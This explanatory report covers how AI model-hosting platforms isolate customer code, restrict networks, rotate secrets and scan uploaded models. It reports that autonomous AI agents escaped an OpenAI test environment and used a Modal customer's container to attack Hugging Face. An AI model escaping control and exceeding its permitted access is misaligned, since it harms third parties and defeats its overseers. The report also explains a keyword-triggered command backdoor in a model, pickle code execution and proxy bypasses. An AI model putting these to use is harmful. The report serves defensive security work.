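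Cloudflare, which now owns Replicate, took a little over a day to protect its servers. The fix had been in the main Linux code for a month but had not yet reached the older version that most of those servers ran. According to Cloudflare (2026), engineers first tried to remove the faulty module, but reversed the change after finding in a test data centre that other software depended on it. They then wrote a small program that let only approved software use the module, and by the evening of 30 April it protected the whole fleet. Cloudflare began deploying patched kernels on 4 May. It also searched logs going back to 48 hours before the disclosure and found no attack. Together AI, which rents out GPUs and hosts models, disabled the module across its infrastructure and set up checks to keep it disabled after a restart, according to a summary of the company's *From 732 bytes to nowhere*.

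Amazon appears to have patched more slowly. In *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), AWS promised patched kernels for new jobs on SageMaker, its machine-learning service, after 15 May, and for Fargate, which runs containers, by 15 or 19 May depending on the version. The delay of over two weeks did not necessarily let customers attack one another, because where each customer has a virtual machine, exploiting an unpatched guest kernel gives them root only on their own machine. The bulletin does not describe how SageMaker separates its customers, so the dates alone do not show how exposed they were.

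Shared-kernel hosts withstood Copy Fail by patching quickly, but that may become harder. A single Xint Code scan found other serious flaws besides Copy Fail, and Google issued five bulletins between 30 April and 14 May. Hosts that use separate kernels or gVisor have more time to patch each flaw.

### Which hosts use what

Modal, a cloud platform for AI workloads, says in its documentation that it runs customers' containers under gVisor. Chalk, a data platform for machine learning, says it also uses gVisor for its sandboxes and isolates GPU workloads the same way as other workloads. The companies whose platforms Wiz and Unit 42 broke into in 2024 are much vaguer about how they isolate workloads.

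| Host and product | Documented barrier | Since when | A response to the 2024 disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal, containers | gVisor | No date given | No link documented |
| Chalk, sandboxes | gVisor, for CPU and GPU work | No date given | No link documented |
| Google, GKE Sandbox with GPUs | gVisor | GKE version 1.29.2 | No; gVisor's GPU work dates from June 2023 |
| Google, Cloud Run sandboxes | A sandbox of unspecified type | In preview | No; built for AI-generated code |
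| Google, Vertex AI | None specified | – | No change documented |
| AWS, Lambda | Firecracker microVMs | 2018 | No; earlier |
| AWS, SageMaker | None specified in the Copy Fail bulletin | – | No change documented |
| E2B, sandboxes | Firecracker microVMs | By April 2026 | No link documented |
| Daytona, sandboxes | Sysbox containers on a shared kernel | By April 2026 | No link documented |
| Replicate, models | Containers | By January 2024 | No change documented |
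| Hugging Face, models and Spaces | "Sandboxed compute environments" of unspecified type | By April 2024 | Promised better security, without naming a sandbox |
| SAP, AI Core | "Sandboxes" of unspecified type | No date given | Unclear |

None of the entries is a documented case of a host adopting gVisor or microVMs because of the 2024 research. In the entries with dates, the technology predates the research. GKE Sandbox has supported GPUs since version 1.29.2 of Google Cloud's Kubernetes service, but only for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs. Google's customers can turn on GKE Sandbox for their own clusters, but that is not evidence that Vertex AI uses it.

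Hosts that began by selling a place to run untrusted code tend to say which sandbox they use, because it is part of why customers choose them. Hugging Face and SAP sell models and business software, and "sandboxed" in their documents could mean anything from a hardened container to a virtual machine. At Replicate, the toolkit attack reached the node from a customer's container, which suggests that no virtual machine separated the two at the time, though Replicate could have added one since.

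### Root inside a container on Modal

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents that had broken out of a test environment at OpenAI ran code inside Modal's sandboxes. Fortune (2026) confirmed that they breached a Modal customer the same week they breached Hugging Face. The customer had set up a public web address that compiled and ran anyone's code without a login. The agents sent it their own code, gained root inside the container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

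A program with root access inside a gVisor container can change anything in the container because the Sentry treats it as root, but the host kernel still handles it as part of a restricted process. Modal said that its isolation was "not compromised in any way" and that no other customer's workloads were affected. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said much the same to Fortune and Reuters; Willison (2026) reproduced the Reuters statement.

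Those accounts all come from Modal, which had good reason to reassure customers, but they are plausible. The customer's open endpoint explains the whole intrusion on Modal's side without any flaw in gVisor. Modal's statement was also more specific than it had to be, because it ruled out effects on other customers as well as a failure of isolation. Daytona's experience with Copy Fail showed that other customers' files can be exposed even when the sandbox boundary holds.

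Modal did not say that the agents had tried to escape, and no public account describes an attempt. They had little reason to try, because the container already gave them what they needed, a machine that would run their code and connect to the internet. The incident shows that root access in one customer's container did not automatically expose the others, but it is weak evidence that gVisor can withstand a capable attacker who wants to get out. Logs of failed escape attempts, or a published test by outside researchers trying to break gVisor, would be stronger evidence.

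After the incident, Modal advised customers to require a login on anything public, restrict which addresses can connect to their containers, and limit outgoing traffic to what the application needs.

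## Closing network paths inside the platform and out to the internet

A customer's container can try to reach the provider's internal services, the cloud metadata service or the internet. Each of these paths needs its own control. A firewall at the edge of the platform, for example, can't block requests to the metadata service, because those requests never reach the firewall.

| Path from the container | What an attacker gains | Main control |
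|---|---|---|
| To an internal service | Other customers' prompts, files or images | Rules enforced outside the pod, encryption, and a login on every service |
| To the metadata service | The node's identity and permissions | A hop limit of one, with session tokens required |
| To the internet | Remote control of the container, a way to send data out, and a base for attacking others | A default-deny rule, with exceptions that a proxy checks |

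### Replicate's 24-hour fix

AWS's *Network security* notes that Kubernetes lets every pod in a cluster contact every other pod by default. Operators restrict this with network policies, which list permitted connections. Once a policy covers a pod, Kubernetes allows only the connections that a policy permits, according to Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters*.

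A network policy would not have protected Replicate's queue. Policies apply to whole pods, and the customer's container shared a pod with the provider's container, which needed its connection to the queue.

Wiz could exploit that connection because its container ran as root with two Linux capabilities, which are root privileges that an operator can grant separately. CAP_NET_RAW lets a program capture and forge packets, and CAP_NET_ADMIN lets it change network settings such as routes. A forged packet must carry the right sequence number, which keeps the data in order, but anyone who can read the traffic can work out that number.

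Replicate responded by encrypting all internal traffic and removing certain network privileges from model containers, according to the notice by nickstenning. These were presumably the two privileges Wiz had used.

Encryption hides prompts and results from anyone listening. It also stops forged commands, because each encrypted message includes a code that only holders of the secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong code. Encryption alone would still have let an attacker interrupt the connection or redirect it to a false server. The redirection fails only if the provider's container checks the server's certificate.

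Removing the privileges stops the customer's container from capturing or forging packets. The container may still be able to open an ordinary connection to Redis, but Redis requires a password. The precaution dates back to at least about 2020, when an AWS expert answering a question on Amazon's support forum, *Custom container not running under root account*, listed NET_RAW among the capabilities that SageMaker removes from customers' containers.

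Neither change protects the queue from an attacker with root access to the node. The provider's container has to hold the password and the decrypted traffic in memory, where the attacker can read both. Replicate kept the shared queue, and Ben-Sasson and Riancho later obtained its password from a node.

### Why SAP's traffic rules failed

SAP used Istio, a service mesh, to restrict its customers' jobs. A mesh sends each pod's traffic through a small proxy that runs beside the application. Packet rules inside the pod divert traffic to the proxy but exempt the proxy's own traffic, which would otherwise loop back to it. The rules identify the proxy's traffic by its user ID, 1337. Wiz ran its own job under that ID, so the job's traffic bypassed the proxy.

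Google Cloud warns operators not to trust a mesh's routing as a security boundary, because workloads can bypass the proxy in various ways. Linkerd, a competing mesh, gives the same warning about its own product in its *Egress* documentation. Both warnings concern traffic to the internet, but the weakness applies equally to internal traffic that depends on the same proxy. A network policy enforced by the node would have applied to SAP's job regardless of the user ID it ran under.

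SAP does not appear to have published what it changed in its network, and Wiz's timeline gives only the dates of the fixes. SAP may have made its check on new pods reject the two dangerous settings, added rules outside the pod or put logins on the internal services. Rejecting those settings alone would not stop an attacker who found another way around the proxy.

Some internal connections have to stay open. At Hugging Face, the build process for Spaces needed to store finished images in the image registry, so blocking the registry would have broken the product. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries and limiting what each user can access. A build job could then store its own customer's image but not overwrite anyone else's.

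### Counting hops to the metadata service

The metadata service gave Wiz the identity of a Hugging Face node, but the team still needed a token for the Kubernetes cluster. Amazon's command-line tool issues one to anyone who has the node's identity and knows the cluster's name. The researchers failed to guess the name, then found that the node could also list machines in the account. A label on those machines contained the cluster's name.

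Wiz recommended closing this path with IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, and a hop limit. The older version answers any request, while IMDSv2 requires a program to get a session token first and include it in later requests. The hop limit controls how far the reply containing the token can travel.

AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* gives a range of 1 to 64 for the limit. It works through a counter called time to live, which every internet packet carries. Each machine that forwards a packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet if the result is zero. A pod normally has its own network, separate from the node's, so the node has to forward packets to it. With a hop limit of one, a pod's request for a token goes like this:

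1. A program in the pod asks for a token. Its request starts with an ordinary counter, often 64, and reaches the metadata service.
2. The service sends back a token in a packet whose counter is 1.
3. The packet arrives at the node. If a program on the node had asked for the token, the node would deliver it now, since no forwarding is needed.
4. The pod is one hop further on. The node subtracts one, gets zero and discards the packet, so the program in the pod never receives its token.

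With a limit of two, the counter falls to one at the node and the token reaches the pod.

The limit applies only to the reply that carries the token, so a pod can still request the node's credentials without a token if the operator leaves the older version switched on. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, part of its guide to running Kubernetes securely, notes that pods unable to get a token may fall back to the older version. The operator needs to both require IMDSv2 and lower the limit, because the first setting does not work without the second, as Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* stresses.

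An operator could switch to IMDSv2 and wrongly assume that pods no longer had access to the metadata service, because Amazon's defaults can leave that access open. In August 2020, AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* announced a hop limit of two for new and updated managed node groups, because a limit of one stopped containerised applications from using the service. Amazon's setup instructions, *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, also suggest two for machines that host containers. A machine image marked as supporting IMDSv2 also starts with a limit of two unless the account or launch settings override it.

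A limit of two makes sense for a company whose own applications need the metadata service, but an AI platform running strangers' code has little reason to accept it, since Amazon offers other ways to give a pod its own credentials. Amazon's security guide recommends a limit of one for pods that do not need the node's permissions. It advises against switching the service off, because some node management software depends on it.

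A hop limit doesn't block pods that use the host's own network, which Kubernetes allows through the setting `hostNetwork: true`. AWS (2025) states that these pods always have access to the metadata service. They share the node's network, so the reply reaches them without an extra hop. A platform therefore has to refuse that setting for customers' pods. It also has to protect its own pods that use it, since an attacker who takes one over gets the node's identity.

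The hop limit is specific to Amazon, but pods can reach a metadata service by default on other clouds too. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* lists Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean among them. It recommends blocking the service with network policies and giving the node's credentials as few permissions as possible. Datadog also suggests a network policy on Amazon, as a second layer.

Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had resolved Wiz's findings, but it did not say whether it had adopted the hop limit. In July 2026, according to the security company Elastic, an intruder in one of Hugging Face's worker pods again moved towards control of the node and cluster.

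### What outbound rules can stop

Wiz's first malicious model at Hugging Face opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection through which the researchers could send commands to the container. Attackers favour this method because many firewalls, including Google Cloud's by default, block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. Outgoing connections also let an attacker download tools, send out stolen data and attack other companies from the provider's machines, as the AI agents on Modal did in July 2026.

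Egress control limits the outside addresses that a workload may contact. Google Cloud's guide describes a fairly strict design. The lowest-priority rule denies all outgoing traffic from the network, and a higher-priority rule lets a few gateway machines contact the internet on ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports. Customers' pods run on other machines and can reach the internet only through a proxy on the gateways, which checks each request against an allowlist. The proxy might let one team's pods contact a single website and refuse all their other requests.

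The proxy is useful because a website's numerical addresses change often and may be shared with other sites. An allowlist of names avoids that problem, but it works only if DNS translates those names into the correct addresses. If the application encrypts its own request, the gateway cannot apply rules based on which workload sent it or what it contains. Google prefers that applications send unencrypted requests to the proxy beside them. That proxy encrypts the requests on the way to the gateway, which checks them and opens a new encrypted connection to the website.

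Such a design is hard to apply to model hosting because customers' code has legitimate reasons to connect to many destinations. The code may download model weights when it starts, install Python packages, read training data from the customer's storage or call another company's service. Some of these connections can be replaced. AWS's *Private package installation in Amazon SageMaker running in internet-free mode* describes how data scientists can install packages without direct internet access, and a platform can fetch weights and data before the customer's code starts.

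#### Checks inside the application

Some applications accept a web address from a user and check that it is not internal before fetching it. This check is weaker than a network rule that blocks internal addresses. An attacker who controls a domain can point it to a harmless address during the check and to the metadata service a moment later, when the application makes the request. An allowed website can also redirect the application to a forbidden address. An attacker who can run code in the container can bypass the check by opening a connection directly.

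A proxy inside the pod needs a firewall behind it because a network rule applies to the actual destination of every packet, whichever program sent it. Big Bang's *Enforcing egress traffic using Istio's authorization policies*, documentation from a US Defense Department software project, warns that an attacker who bypasses the proxy can contact outside services directly, and points operators to network policies.

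#### Ways out that remain

Wiz could have kept running commands in its container at Hugging Face even if outgoing connections had been blocked. For convenience, the team had replaced its reverse shell with a model that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when it received a secret keyword, and returned the output as its prediction. The output left through the service's normal answers, which no provider can block without shutting down the product.

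Replicate's notifications provided another way out. Restricting the model container's outgoing traffic would not have blocked the notifications Wiz redirected, because Replicate's own system sent them. Allowlists have a similar gap when they include a large storage or code-sharing site where an attacker may also have an account.

Egress control makes stealing large models slower and easier to notice, and it could have stopped the agents on Modal from using a customer's container to attack Hugging Face. But it cannot replace the barriers that keep a container from reaching other customers' data.

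### What the providers allow by default

Amazon documents its defaults most fully. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) states that SageMaker's training and inference containers have internet access by default, and warns that malicious code in them could send a customer's data to a remote host. Customers can route the traffic through their own private network, but they have to configure it correctly. A simpler option, network isolation, blocks all outgoing connections, including those to Amazon's own storage, although machines running the same training job can still communicate with one another.

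SageMaker can run isolated jobs because it downloads the data and uploads the results itself, outside the customer's container. The container also receives no AWS credentials. Malicious code inside it therefore has no direct connection out and no cloud identity to misuse, which is more protection than an internet block alone would give. Two of Amazon's ready-made containers do not support isolation because they need direct access to storage.

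Amazon requires network isolation for models that customers buy from other companies on its marketplace. According to AWS's *Service restrictions and quotas*, any calls that sellers' containers make to the internet or to AWS services will fail. But a customer who downloads a stranger's free model and runs it in an ordinary SageMaker container gets this protection only if they turn it on.

| Service | Outbound access by default | Stricter option |
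|---|---|---|
| SageMaker training and inference | Open | Network isolation, or the customer's private network |
| SageMaker notebooks outside a private network | Open | Private network with direct access disabled |
| SageMaker marketplace models | None | Already required |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Ports 80, 443 and 8080 | None in the general guide to Spaces |
| Google Vertex AI | Unclear | Unclear |
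| Replicate | Unclear; apparently open to Wiz in January 2024 | Unclear |

SageMaker notebooks, in which data scientists write and test code, have direct internet access by default, contrary to Amazon's own advice. AWS documents an automated security check that fails any notebook with this access and rates the problem "High".

Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* states that applications can make requests only on ports 80, 443 and 8080. This stops an application from connecting directly to most databases or sending email through the usual ports. It does little against data theft, because an attacker's server can receive stolen data on port 443 through what looks like ordinary web traffic.

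Hugging Face may also block some destinations. In the forum thread *n8n Space failing to reach external APIs (Facebook/Telegram)*, about an automation tool, one participant suspected that the company was deliberately restricting services useful for building bots. Even if this guess is right, blocking specific sites leaves all others available.

It is harder to establish what Google allows a Vertex AI training job or deployed model to contact. Unit 42 reported that Google had fixed the two flaws it found, but those concerned permissions, not network access. For Replicate, the best evidence is the 2024 attack, in which Wiz tunnelled traffic from its internet server back into the model container. This probably required the container to open an outbound connection.

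## Rotating secrets and narrowing what each one opens

At SAP, Wiz collected working credentials from a log server, a deployment server and the cluster's store of secrets. A secret is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove it may use a service. Most services accept a secret from anyone who has a copy, so an attacker who finds one can often reach more systems without breaking through another defense.

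A platform cannot keep every secret away from the machines that run customers' code, because a node needs credentials to fetch images and a customer's application may need a key to read the customer's own data. Providers therefore also try to limit what a thief can do with a secret, in four ways.

### Four measures against a stolen secret

A revoked secret stops working, but someone first has to know or suspect that it has leaked. Rotation replaces a secret on a schedule, such as every 30 days, whether or not anyone suspects a leak. A short-lived secret expires after minutes or hours, and the program that uses it has to obtain another. Narrowing limits what a secret opens, for example to one storage folder instead of a whole account, or to reading without writing.

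| Measure | Against a thief who left with a copy | Against an intruder still inside |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking | Ends access at once | Ends access until the intruder finds the replacement |
| Rotating on a schedule | Ends access at the next change | Little effect, if the intruder can read the new secret too |
| Shortening its life | Ends access within minutes or hours | Little effect, if the intruder can obtain fresh ones |
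| Narrowing what it opens | Limits the loss while the secret works | Limits the loss until the intruder finds another secret |

Token expiry does little against an intruder who is still inside. Kubernetes, for example, gives pods tokens that expire, and software on the node replaces each one before it runs out, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains. Anyone with root on the node can read the new token as soon as it arrives.

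Revoking a secret stops such an intruder only if the provider also closes the route to it. It therefore makes sense for the provider to close that route and remove the intruder before issuing new credentials, though it may have to revoke the most dangerous exposed credentials immediately and accept an outage. Hugging Face listed all of these steps after the July 2026 intrusion, along with a wider precautionary rotation.

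### A 30-day key and a 13-hour intruder

If a provider changes a key every 30 days and the old key stops working at each change, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another 15 days on average. This schedule would rarely stop an intruder who needs only hours. According to Willison, the 2026 intruder went from one Hugging Face pod to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

| Key changes every | Average time left when stolen | Chance that it expires within 13 hours |
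|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 8% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 54% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% |

The defence in the last row works only if the thief has just the one copy of the key. An intruder who still controls the machine could use a short script to read the new key the required 13 or so times in 13 hours.

Suppose the provider has ten clusters with equal amounts of customer data. If one key opens all ten, its theft exposes all the data, however often the provider changes the key. Giving each cluster its own key limits the exposure from one stolen key to a tenth of the data, but only if the provider keeps the keys apart. If a deployment tool stores all ten, an intruder who takes over that shared component can open every cluster.

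Separate keys also make revocation easier. Cancelling a shared key interrupts every program that depends on it, so an operator may hesitate to cancel it over a doubtful alarm. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends a separate token for each application or use, so that the owner can cancel one without disturbing the others.

### The Spaces incident of May 2024

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces. Wiz had published its research eight weeks earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

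Customers store secrets in Spaces so their applications can use private models or outside services. Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had seen "a subset of Spaces' secrets", according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reported that the company had detected the access earlier that week and emailed affected users before the public notice. The number of people affected was unclear, according to TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

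Hugging Face brought in outside forensic experts and revoked the Hugging Face tokens it found among the exposed secrets. It could not revoke keys that other companies had issued, such as a customer's key to a cloud account, which only the customer could replace. This is presumably why it advised users to refresh "any key or token", not just its own.

Hugging Face also removed organisation tokens, introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets and improved its detection of leaked tokens, according to a list of improvements quoted in TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. Fine-grained tokens, which open only what their owner chooses, became the default.

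#### Organisation tokens

An organisation token belonged to a whole organisation rather than to one member. If several people and programs use the same token, a log of its use cannot show which of them acted. Hugging Face said removing these tokens would make activity easier to trace and audit.

Organisations still needed credentials for automated work that would keep working after an employee left. In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced service accounts, which belong to an organisation rather than an individual, for its Enterprise customers. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, administrators can give these accounts access only through fine-grained tokens. Service accounts restore some of what organisation tokens offered, with separate permissions for each task.

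#### The key management service

A key management service holds encryption keys in a separate system and encrypts or decrypts data for authorized programs. Someone who copies the platform's database therefore cannot read the secrets in it.

The customer's application still needs its secret in readable form, so some part of the platform must be able to request decryption, and an attacker who controls that part can request it too. trackr.live describes the same limit in Kubernetes. Amazon's managed version has encrypted all the data in the control plane's store by default since Kubernetes 1.28, but the control plane decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it. Wiz read its own test account's keys at SAP in much the same way.

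Hugging Face did not explain how the May 2024 intruder reached the secrets, so it is unclear how much the new service would have helped. It would have helped a great deal if the intruder had copied a database, but very little if the intruder was inside the program that passes secrets to applications.

#### Fine-grained tokens

Hugging Face's older "classic" tokens come in two kinds. A read token opens every repository its owner can read, including private ones that belong to the owner's organisations. A write token can also change every repository the owner can change. If a customer put a classic read token in a Space to load one private model, a leak of that token exposed every other private model the customer could read.

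The owner of a fine-grained token chooses which repositories it can access and what it can do with them. In Hugging Face's example, an application that needs one restricted model uses a token that can open that model but none of the customer's private ones.

Fine-grained tokens can still grant broad access, though. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions for these tokens in July 2026, including one called "Full Access". A developer in a hurry can pick it and end up with much the same exposure as before.

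### The classic tokens are still there

In 2024 Hugging Face also promised to end the classic tokens "in the near future", as soon as fine-grained tokens could do everything the old ones did, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

In August 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's documentation still listed classic read and write tokens alongside fine-grained ones, but recommended using only fine-grained tokens in production. Organisations accepted both kinds by default, according to the company's guide for administrators. On the paid Team and Enterprise plans, administrators could refuse classic tokens or require approval for fine-grained ones.

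Hugging Face had therefore not yet kept its promise at that point. The promise was conditional, so the company could wait, and classic tokens may still do something that fine-grained ones cannot. But a "Full Access" preset suggests that the gap is now small. The more likely obstacle is the number of scripts and applications that would stop working, although Hugging Face has not given this as a reason.

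Other changes went further than the 2024 list. Anyone who finds somebody else's Hugging Face token can now submit it to the company, which cancels it immediately and emails the owner. The person reporting it needs no rights over the account. This adds little risk, because anyone who can submit a token already has a copy. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so an attacker cannot use it to test guesses.

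Customers can also avoid storing some tokens. Developers often publish models from an automated build system, which used to need a permanent Hugging Face token stored in its settings. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), the build system can instead prove its identity at the start of each run with a signed statement from its own provider. It then receives a short-lived token, which can be limited to one repository. There is no token to steal between runs, though an attacker inside a running build could still take the current one.

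The protection offered by narrow tokens like these depends on the credential a program exchanges for them. Hugging Face's file-transfer system, Xet, requires a separate token for each branch, or parallel version, of a repository. Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* explains that a client gets these tokens by presenting an ordinary Hugging Face token. A thief with a Xet token can reach only one branch, but one with a classic write token can request Xet tokens for everything its owner can change.

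### Credentials the researchers had reached

A provider that fixes a flaw also has to replace the secrets that the flaw exposed, even when the person who found it meant no harm, because the provider can rarely be sure that nobody else found it first.

#### SAP

According to Wiz's timeline, SAP rotated "relevant secrets" along with its first fix, but the timeline doesn't specify which ones. After Wiz bypassed that fix, any new secret reachable through the second route stayed exposed for the 77 days until SAP finished the repairs. The timeline includes no second rotation. SAP may have done one without announcing it, since its own public acknowledgement only lists Wiz among the researchers it thanks.

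Wiz could also have read secrets that SAP could not replace. Customers had given AI Core their keys to Amazon, SAP's HANA databases and Docker Hub, a public image registry. Each customer would have had to cancel the Amazon and Docker keys through their own accounts with those companies. Neither SAP nor Wiz is known to have told customers to replace their keys, perhaps because, according to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

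Several of SAP's own secrets gave more access than necessary. Wiz confirmed that one key to an image registry at Google allowed both reading and writing, though a cluster that only fetches images doesn't need write access. With a read-only key, an attacker could still have copied SAP's images and searched them for trade secrets, but could not have planted altered images for other services to run.

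#### Replicate

The original attack on Replicate used a connection that was already logged in, so rotating the queue's password every hour would have made no difference. A summary of the notice by nickstenning mentions no new credentials, and Wiz told customers they did not need to do anything.

In the later attack through NVIDIA's toolkit, however, the researchers did read the queue's password from the node. Ben-Sasson and Riancho said that they had worked with Replicate to fix the issues, but did not say whether Replicate changed the password. They also did not say whether DigitalOcean replaced the Kubernetes credentials they had found on one of its nodes. Both companies may well have made these changes, which are routine after an incident.

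Replacing the queue's password would have shut out anyone with an old copy, but the new password would still have been on a machine running customers' code and would still have opened a queue holding everyone's prompts. Giving each node its own login, limited to the jobs assigned to that node, would have reduced the number of prompts exposed by a single escape.

### Why a stolen signing key defeats short-lived tokens

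Many services accept signed tokens so that they do not have to check every request with a central server. A program called the issuer creates them:

1. The issuer writes a short statement with the user's identity, the service the token is for and the time it expires.
2. It signs the statement with a private key.
3. The service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It then checks that the token is meant for that service and has not expired.

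A stolen ten-minute token works for ten minutes at most. But someone who steals the private key, as the intruder at Hugging Face did in July 2026, can carry out the first two steps without the issuer, choosing the identity and expiry time and signing another token when one runs out. The issuer's logs contain no record of these tokens.

Limiting each token to one service does not help either if the attacker holds the signing key. The limit stops a thief from using a token meant for a storage service on the Kubernetes control plane, but someone with the key can create a token for any service. According to trackr.live, a service can still refuse a correctly signed token if it decides for itself what the named user may do. The attacker would then have to impersonate a user with the right permissions.

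The provider has to replace the key itself, which takes more than creating a new one. Services usually get their public keys from a list that the issuer publishes. During a changeover, the list normally contains both the old key and the new one so that tokens already in use keep working. Forged tokens also keep working until the provider removes the old key and each service loads the updated list.

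Services can take hours to stop trusting a signing key that the provider has removed, because they keep their own copies of the list of valid keys. If a service refreshes its copy every six hours and last did so at 11:55, and the provider removes the old key at noon, the service will accept tokens forged with that key until 17:55. If tokens expired after ten minutes, an attacker would need to sign only about 36 of them to keep access for that long. Services that check each token with the issuer can refuse forgeries sooner.

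A provider can prevent theft of the private key by keeping it in a key management service that signs statements but never releases the key. Amazon's service supports Ed25519, a signature method common in such tokens. An attacker who takes over the issuer can still request signatures, but only until the provider withdraws the issuer's permission. trackr.live recommends adding a small program in front of the key that checks the identity, destination and lifetime in each statement before requesting a signature. An attacker in the issuer could then obtain only the kinds of token the program allows. However, every new token requires a network request, and an outage in the key service would stop the platform from issuing any.

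## Scanning uploaded models and replacing unsafe file formats

Network rules and narrow credentials limit what hostile code can reach once it is running. A platform can also try to detect a dangerous model before anyone loads it. Hugging Face already scanned uploaded models in 2024, but Wiz found that it still ran the pickle models it flagged.

In its reply to the research, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle, do nothing, or keep allowing it while reducing the risk. It chose the last option "for now" and did not rule out ending support later. To reduce the risk, it used scanners, warnings and a safer format called safetensors.

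### How a pickle file runs a command

Python rebuilds a pickled object by following instructions that add values to a stack or remove them from it. Most instructions add something harmless, such as a number or text. The dangerous ones are the import instructions, which fetch an existing function by name, and `REDUCE`, which calls it.

A pickle file can only name functions that already exist on the machine. It cannot define a new one. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how attackers get around this, using a printed message in place of an attack:

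1. An import instruction puts `exec` on the stack. This is Python's built-in function for running a piece of text as code.
2. The next instructions add the text, in this case a command to print the message.
3. `REDUCE` takes both off the stack and calls `exec` with the text, and the message appears.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the original data as usual.

Because of the last step, the victim still gets a working file and may notice nothing. A scanner cannot simply reject every file that imports and calls functions, because harmless models do this too, for example to rebuild their tensors, the grids of numbers that hold the weights.

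### How scanners judge a file

Hugging Face's scanner uses a standard Python tool that reads a file's instructions without running them. It lists the imported functions and compares them with lists of safe and unsafe names. The website shows the imports beside the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof".

A denylist blocks only the functions it names, so it misses any dangerous function not on the list. An allowlist permits only the functions it names and rejects everything else, including harmless functions from less common libraries. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner ModelScan uses a denylist and its rival Fickling uses an allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face developed with Microsoft, combines the two.

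A scanner often cannot tell whether a model is malicious from the name of a function it imports. Many YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, need Python's `getattr` function to load. Attackers can use the same function, so all three scanners flagged harmless YOLO models. To distinguish harmless models from malicious ones, a scanner has to examine what the file does with the function after importing it.

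Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that checks files for patterns taken from known malware. It originally did not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since added detection of dangerous code in common model formats.

### Safetensors and restricted loaders

A safetensors file begins with a header that describes each tensor, followed by the raw numbers. The header can be at most 100 MB, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loading program only reads the descriptions and copies the numbers into memory. The security company Trail of Bits has audited the format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that it loads about 100 times faster than pickle on a CPU, which gives developers a reason to switch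 even if they aren't worried about attacks.

The drawback is that a safetensors file does not contain the whole model, so the loading program must already have the code that arranges the numbers into layers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that developers who convert older models also run into errors and compatibility problems, and that some worry the converted model will behave differently.

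Restricted loaders keep the pickle format but permit only a limited set of functions. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has used one by default since version 2.6. *PickleBall* tested the PyTorch loader's rules on 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the rules would block. Developers of flair, a text-processing library, had switched the restriction off so their models would work. PickleBall's own loader builds a separate allowlist for each library from its source code. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of 252 harmless ones.

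A loader advertised as safe can still have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reported six previously unknown flaws that let a model run an attacker's code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another model-building library, whose format describes models mainly as data. Safetensors avoids much of this risk because it does not describe a complete model.

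Hugging Face has not removed unsafe loading from all of its own software. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Accelerate library that lets a malicious checkpoint (a saved training state) run code. Hugging Face said in October 2025 that it would make no changes.

#### How widely developers use safetensors

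By April 2026, Hugging Face was calling safetensors the default format for distributing models on its site. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models, but these included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

That is far below the 45% that PickleBall reported for March 2025, but PickleBall counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only recent ones. New models have probably moved away from pickle much faster than the collection as a whole. Neither figure gives the exact share for safetensors, since repositories without pickle may use other formats.

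Converting a model to a safer format does not always remove the danger, because owners often keep the old pickle file beside the new one. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, compared with more than 400 million for those with only pickle.

### What happens to a flagged model

Hugging Face scans files each time someone uploads a change. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page advises the owner to remove the file. The page doesn't mention automatic removal or any block on downloading or running the model. A user who asked on the company's forum whether an "unsafe" label could end their account learned that it was only a warning.

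Some files have no label because the scan is pending or has failed. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files that looked like pickle models, and 1,266 of them had no valid scan result. At least 685 of those 1,266 did use pickle.

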